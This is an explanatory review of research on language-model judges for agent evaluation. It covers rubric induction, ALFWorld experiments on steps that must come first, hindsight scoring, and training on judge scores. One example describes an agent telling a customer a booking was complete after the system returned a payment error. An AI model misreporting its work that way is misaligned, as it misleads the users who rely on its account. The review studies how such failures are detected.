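*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* describes RubricForge, the only one of the four repairs that its developers tested on agents. RubricForge starts with a generic list of criteria, which a judge uses to score trajectories whose true outcomes are known. A language model reads the cases the judge got wrong and rewrites the list. RubricForge keeps the version that agrees best with the true outcomes, and the judge uses it to score new trajectories without access to their true outcomes.

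In a customer-service benchmark, the test set had 52 failed attempts and 10 successful ones. The judge passed 9 of the failures with the generic list and 6 with the evolved list, a reduction of a third, although the paper describes it as about half. In one of the three additional failures the judge caught with the evolved list, the booking system had returned the error "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer that the booking was complete. The improvement in overall agreement with the true outcomes was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). With either list, the judge recognised only 2 of the 10 successes. On a shopping benchmark, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. All these results come from one 7-billion-parameter model.

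The evolved customer-service list, which was learned from true outcomes, includes two prerequisite steps, confirming the customer's identity and looking up the order. Removing either one did not change the judge's results in this small test. Only removing the criterion that the agent must fulfil the request increased the number of false passes, from 6 to 7.

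## ALFWorld: when a judge recognises a step that had to come first

A judge can also improve without a better list. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (November 2026), Liu and colleagues give the judge no list and instead vary how much of an attempt it sees and which question it answers about each action. They also train agents on the judge's scores, which Web-Shepherd's developers left to future work.

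### A cold mug in the cabinet

The main test is ALFWorld, which Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) made by turning a set of simulated household chores into a text game. The player reads what is in view and types commands such as "go to cabinet 1". In some tasks, the player must put one object in a certain place, put two objects of the same kind in one place, or look at an object under a lamp. In the others, the player must clean, heat or cool an object before putting it in a certain place.

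The task "put a heated mug in the cabinet" states that the mug must be hot, but the player has to work out that this means taking it to the microwave first. Heating is a non-blocking step, so the game lets the player put a cold mug in the cabinet but doesn't count the task as complete. Weighting by feasibility therefore wouldn't flag the cold mug.

ALFWorld skips many mundane steps. A single "heat" command covers putting a mug in the microwave and switching it on, so the game tests the order of steps more than their detail.

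Liu and colleagues tested six models. Three are decision models, which return probabilities or scores instead of text: Jev, Perplexity's Decider v1.2 and OpenAI's GPT Decisions. The other three are general language models with reasoning switched off. Two of these are versions of Qwen3.8-27B, the model from which Perplexity made Decider. One version writes out its probabilities ("prompted"), while for the other the researchers read them from its first output token ("constrained"). The third general model is GPT-6 Luna, the basis of GPT Decisions.

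Each model first played 140 tasks as an actor, choosing every command, with at most 30 commands per task. The middle column pools the 68 tasks that require cleaning, heating or cooling.

| Actor | Two independent subgoals | Ordered subgoals | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 70.8% | 14.7% | 42.9% |
| Decider v1.2 | 83.3% | 41.2% | 63.6% |
| GPT Decisions | 62.5% | 26.5% | 52.9% |
| Qwen, prompted | 79.2% | 23.5% | 49.3% |
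| Qwen, constrained | 75.0% | 17.6% | 45.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.5% | 8.8% | 34.3% |

Every model did much worse when the order mattered. In many failures, the model carried the unheated object straight to its destination and put it down. The same gap appeared for all six models on a second set of tasks. However, overall scores varied a lot between the two sets, with GPT-6 Luna rising from 34.3% to 55.2%. Each model also played each task only once.

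### An easier subgoal gets in the way

To test whether the models knew the missing step, Liu and colleagues collected 116 situations in which the player stands at the destination holding an object that still needs cleaning, heating or cooling. In each situation, every model chose a command twice, once for the full goal ("put a heated mug on the side table") and once for a goal without the placement ("heat a mug").

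With the full goal, Jev gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and 14.6% to commands that led towards the required change. Without the placement, these figures became 2.5% and 77.6%. The other five models shifted in the same direction. The models could evidently identify the commands for heating a mug, and favoured them when the placement was removed.

However, the shorter goal also changes the adjective "heated" to the instruction "heat", and the wording seems to matter a lot. ALFWorld words some tasks as steps ("clean some butterknife and put it in drawer") and others as a goal ("put a clean butterknife in drawer"). Yang and colleagues found that when the task's wording pointed to the wrong command, Jev chose correctly 68% of the time if the task listed the steps and 6% if it stated only the goal.

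They also asked Jev separately for the next subgoal. It was right every time for tasks that listed the steps, but only 33% of the time for tasks that stated a goal, and its wrong answers always skipped to putting the object away. Jev also followed the order in which a sentence mentioned the actions. When the task was to put a knife in a drawer "after cleaning it", it chose correctly 24% of the time, compared with 69% when the sentence mentioned cleaning first.

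Jev therefore has the knowledge but doesn't reliably name the step that has to come first, and sometimes it names the step without acting on it. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li and colleagues examined 183 of Jev's wrong choices in ALFWorld. In 41% of them, Jev answered every factual question correctly but named the wrong next subgoal. In another 37%, it got both the facts and the subgoal right but chose a command that didn't serve the subgoal. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern in simple grid worlds, where agents often represented relevant information more reliably than they acted on it.

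Reporting bias doesn't explain this failure well, because the task itself mentions that the mug must be hot. The failure may be much rarer in models that reason before answering. With reasoning on, GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 95.3% of the 644 ALFWorld situations that Li and colleagues used, compared with 71.6% for Jev. Telling GPT-6.1 the next subgoal added 0.9 points, far less than the gain for Jev.

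### Hints and a worked example

If a model knows the step but overlooks it, a reminder might be enough. Liu and colleagues restarted the game from the same 116 situations and let each model play on with one of three prompts. The first was the original question, the second added the sentence "Consider possible dependencies among task requirements", and the third also gave an example explaining that a mug must be heated before it goes on the table.

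The general hint changed success by between −2.8 and +5.2 points. The example had larger but uneven effects.

| Actor | Original question | Hint and example |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 19.0% | 24.1% |
| Decider v1.2 | 89.7% | 85.3% |
| GPT Decisions | 20.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen, prompted | 46.6% | 58.6% |
| Qwen, constrained | 41.7% | 58.3% |

GPT-6 Luna's results hardly changed. The example was almost identical to some of the test tasks, so it nearly gave away the answer, but most models still failed often.

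Decider is an exception. It finished the task without help in nearly nine in ten of these situations, but solved only 41% of ordered tasks from the start. Most of its failures on those tasks probably had another cause, such as not finding the object.

Liu and colleagues tested the hints about dependencies only on actors, so the weak results don't show that such hints would fail with a judge. A judge's job is easier in one respect, because it can credit a necessary action without giving up a tempting one.

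The closest work on judges, *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), builds the dependencies into the scoring instead of the prompt. Its method graphs how the criteria for a request depend on each other, then uses the graph to turn the judge's scores into a reward. The method could use such a graph to withhold credit for "the mug is in the cabinet" until "the mug is hot" is true. However, it scores written answers, not an agent's steps.

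### Two choices for the judge

As judges, the same six models scored actions in recorded attempts. Liu and colleagues varied two things:

- **What the judge sees.** It sees either the attempt up to and including the action, without the result, or the whole attempt. The researchers removed any message stating whether the task succeeded.
- **Which question it answers.** One question asks how likely the task is to succeed after this action. The other asks whether the action made "a useful contribution toward completing the goal", and adds that later failure doesn't cancel useful progress and that later success doesn't make a detour useful.

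They first returned to the 116 situations, took the attempts that had gone on to succeed, and asked the judges whether the first action taken from each situation had helped. Jev's average score rose from 0.41 when it saw only the attempt so far to 0.59 when it saw everything, and the other five models' scores also rose. This alone is weak evidence, because a judge that saw the attempt succeed might have raised its scores for every action.

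Liu and colleagues addressed that objection with a second test. They selected 462 attempts that each contained at least one milestone (an action that achieves a subgoal) and at least one action that changed nothing. They gave Jev the whole attempt each time.

| Kind of action | "Will the task succeed?" | "Did the action help?" |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | 0.632 | 0.659 |
| Other | 0.604 | 0.440 |
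| Changed nothing | 0.577 | 0.298 |

The question about success barely separates useful actions from useless ones, because once the judge can see how an attempt ended, the answer is the same for every action in it. Suppose a group contains one successful and one failed attempt of equal length, and the judge gives 1 to every action in the first and 0 to every action in the second, for an average of 0.5. The formula for step scores adds half the difference between a score and the group's average, so every action in the successful attempt gains 0.25 and every action in the failed one loses 0.25. The outcome advantage already does the same thing. If both attempts fail, every score is 0 and the judge adds nothing.

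Asking whether the action helped avoids this problem, but it's unclear how well the test covers mundane steps. Opening the microwave doesn't itself make the mug hot, so steps like it probably count as "other", along with aimless wandering. The judges were unreliable even for milestones. If an attempt had four milestones, for example, Liu and colleagues checked how many were among the judge's four highest-scoring actions. By this measure, Decider missed 36.5% of milestones and GPT-6 Luna missed 54.1%.

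### The mug, step by step

In the attempt with the cold mug, the agent takes a mug from the coffee machine and puts it in the cabinet without heating it. It then takes the mug out, heats it and puts it back. The table gives Jev's answers on whether each action helped. The last two columns apply the same formula using the average score of this one attempt, whereas real training uses the average of the whole group and adds the outcome advantage.

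| Action | Seen up to the action | With its result | Whole attempt | Effect on policy, up to the action | Effect on policy, whole attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put cold mug in cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.60 | +0.14 | −0.01 |
| Take mug back out | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Go to microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.50 | −0.14 | −0.06 |
| Open microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.76 | −0.15 | +0.07 |
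| Heat mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| Put hot mug in cabinet | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.85 | +0.09 | +0.11 |

When Jev saw only the attempt so far, it made the same mistake as a judge that it had made as an actor. Its scores would train a policy to put the cold mug away and avoid the microwave. Seeing the result of each action made this worse, because the results showed the mug in the cabinet. The score for opening the microwave rose only when Jev could see the agent heat the mug next.

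Using the whole attempt corrected much of the error but not all of it. Putting the cold mug in the cabinet still scored 0.60, more than going to the microwave, so the policy would lose slightly more reward for going to the microwave than for putting the mug away cold.

The score of 0.76 for opening the microwave is also less impressive than it looks, because ALFWorld doesn't seem to require this step. Yang and colleagues mention that opening a closed microwave is a reasonable command at points where the game's expert heats the object straight away, which implies heating works with the door closed. Jev's score would be right in a real kitchen, but Jev may have given it because heating came next, not because heating required the door to be opened first. The records of successful attempts that SCALAR uses have the same weakness.

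Hindsight probably helps because Jev is better at reading an answer from its input than at working one out. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) found this in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, where Jev came within three points of GPT-6 when the text contained enough to decide the verdict, but fell behind on maths, code and logic.

Yang and colleagues gave Jev similar help before it acted, using software that tried every available command in a copy of the game and showed Jev the results. Jev solved 42 of 134 games on its own, 79 when it saw the game's next message for each command, and 116 when it also saw which new commands would become possible. Going to the sink, for example, makes "clean butterknife" possible. A rule that picked commands by counting words shared with the task solved only 18 games with the same information, so Jev was making use of that information. Unlike judging a finished game from its recording,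 this method needs an exact copy of the environment.

### Training on the scores

Liu and colleagues then used Jev's scores to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In WebShop, the agent must find a product and choose the right options, such as size and colour, before buying it. The policy attempted each task eight times, after which Jev scored every action. The researchers used the same formula to add these scores to the outcome advantage.

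| Training | ALFWorld, all tasks | ALFWorld, ordered subgoals | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only (GRPO) | 72.8% | about 74% | 56.8% |
| Attempt so far, "will it succeed?" | 79.0% | 75.0% | 67.7% |
| Attempt so far, "did it help?" | 78.3% | 79.9% | 66.6% |
| Whole attempt, "will it succeed?" | 69.3% | 70.6% | 68.3% |
| Whole attempt, "did it help?" | 82.9% | 86.8% | 71.4% |

Results were best in both environments when the judge saw the whole attempt and assessed whether each action helped, and the advantage was largest on tasks with ordered subgoals. On tasks with two independent subgoals, this combination reached 65.3%, compared with 73.6% for the judge that saw only the attempt so far and predicted success. This fits the idea that hindsight helps with steps whose value appears later. Asking about success did worse than using no judge in only one case, when Jev saw the whole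 attempt on ALFWorld. The same combination improved results on WebShop, so the harm may be specific to ALFWorld.

The policy trained on the best scores was also faster, completing 74.5% of ALFWorld tasks within 20 actions, compared with 63.6–69.5% for policies trained with the other three judges. A larger policy, with 7 billion parameters, also did better than with the outcome reward alone, reaching 83.8% rather than 77.6% on ALFWorld and 73.6% rather than 66.1% on WebShop. Jev's fees were $22–30 per training run.

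Jev solved 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks as an actor, while its 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 82.9%. The outcome reward alone brought the student to 72.8%, so Jev contributed about 10 percentage points.

Even that figure is approximate. Liu and colleagues took the outcome-only results from Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, rather than running that training themselves. They also trained each policy only once and tested it three times, so the differences between rows could partly reflect luck in a single training run.

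Other methods have done as well or better without a judge. Feng and colleagues find states that several attempts reached, then compare the results of each action taken there. In reruns with the same small model, *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 75.8% on ALFWorld for outcome rewards alone, 85.5% for Feng and colleagues' method, and 90.1% for its own. Its method reached 71.5% on WebShop, almost the same as training with Jev. Liu and colleagues compared Jev's scores only with plain GRPO, so their results show that a judge can credit steps that had to come first, but not that a judge is the best way to do it.

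These other methods need some attempts to succeed, so a judge might have an advantage when none do. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled attempts by the same small model early in training. They found that 96.5% of attempts failed and 85.6% of groups contained no successes. Yet 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts gave a useful signal, such as a valid step towards the goal. A judge that scores individual actions can use that signal when the outcome reward gives none.

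### Steps that no attempt contains

A judge that needs the whole attempt can't help an agent choose its next action. Web-Shepherd has to score a purchase before the agent makes it, when only the attempt so far is available. Jev scored the cold mug at 0.79 with the same limited information. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend decision models for training rather than for filtering actions as they happen. Their tests were short and text-only, with at most 30 actions in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. In longer tasks, the benefit of a step may appear much later or be hard to find in the record.

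Scoring in hindsight also can't credit a step the agent never took. If all eight attempts put a cold mug in the cabinet and none of them heats it, Jev has no heating action to score. Jev could still discourage the mistake by scoring the placement low, but the mug example suggests it might not. Jev first scored that placement 0.90, and the score fell only after later events showed that something had been missing. If the attempt had ended at the placement, Jev would have had only the information it had when it gave the 0.90.

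In ALFWorld, those later events can happen because the game checks whether the mug is hot and continues until it is or time runs out. An agent that brings Anna her juice but leaves the fridge open may finish with nothing in the record to show that the milk will get warm, in which case seeing the whole attempt wouldn't help the judge.

A judge can notice a missing step if it compares the attempt with a procedure. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested this on a simulated customer-support desk, where an agent must check that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. The refund goes through either way, so the check is a non-blocking step. Mohammadi took correct runs and inserted one fault into each copy, such as skipping the check, then measured

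paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of the matching correct runs flagged

On this measure, a judge that flags everything scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1. For faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged, a 14-billion-parameter judge scored 0 when it saw only the request and the reply. It scored 0.69 when it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, and 1.00 when told to check each step. With those last instructions, it caught all 200 faults and flagged none of the 100 correct runs. An 8-billion-parameter judge with the same instructions flagged every correct run, so the method needs a capable enough model.

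As in the work of Liu and colleagues, both the view and the question mattered. But here the judge could detect steps missing from the record, including the skipped eligibility check, because its prompt contained the desk's written procedure, which listed that check.
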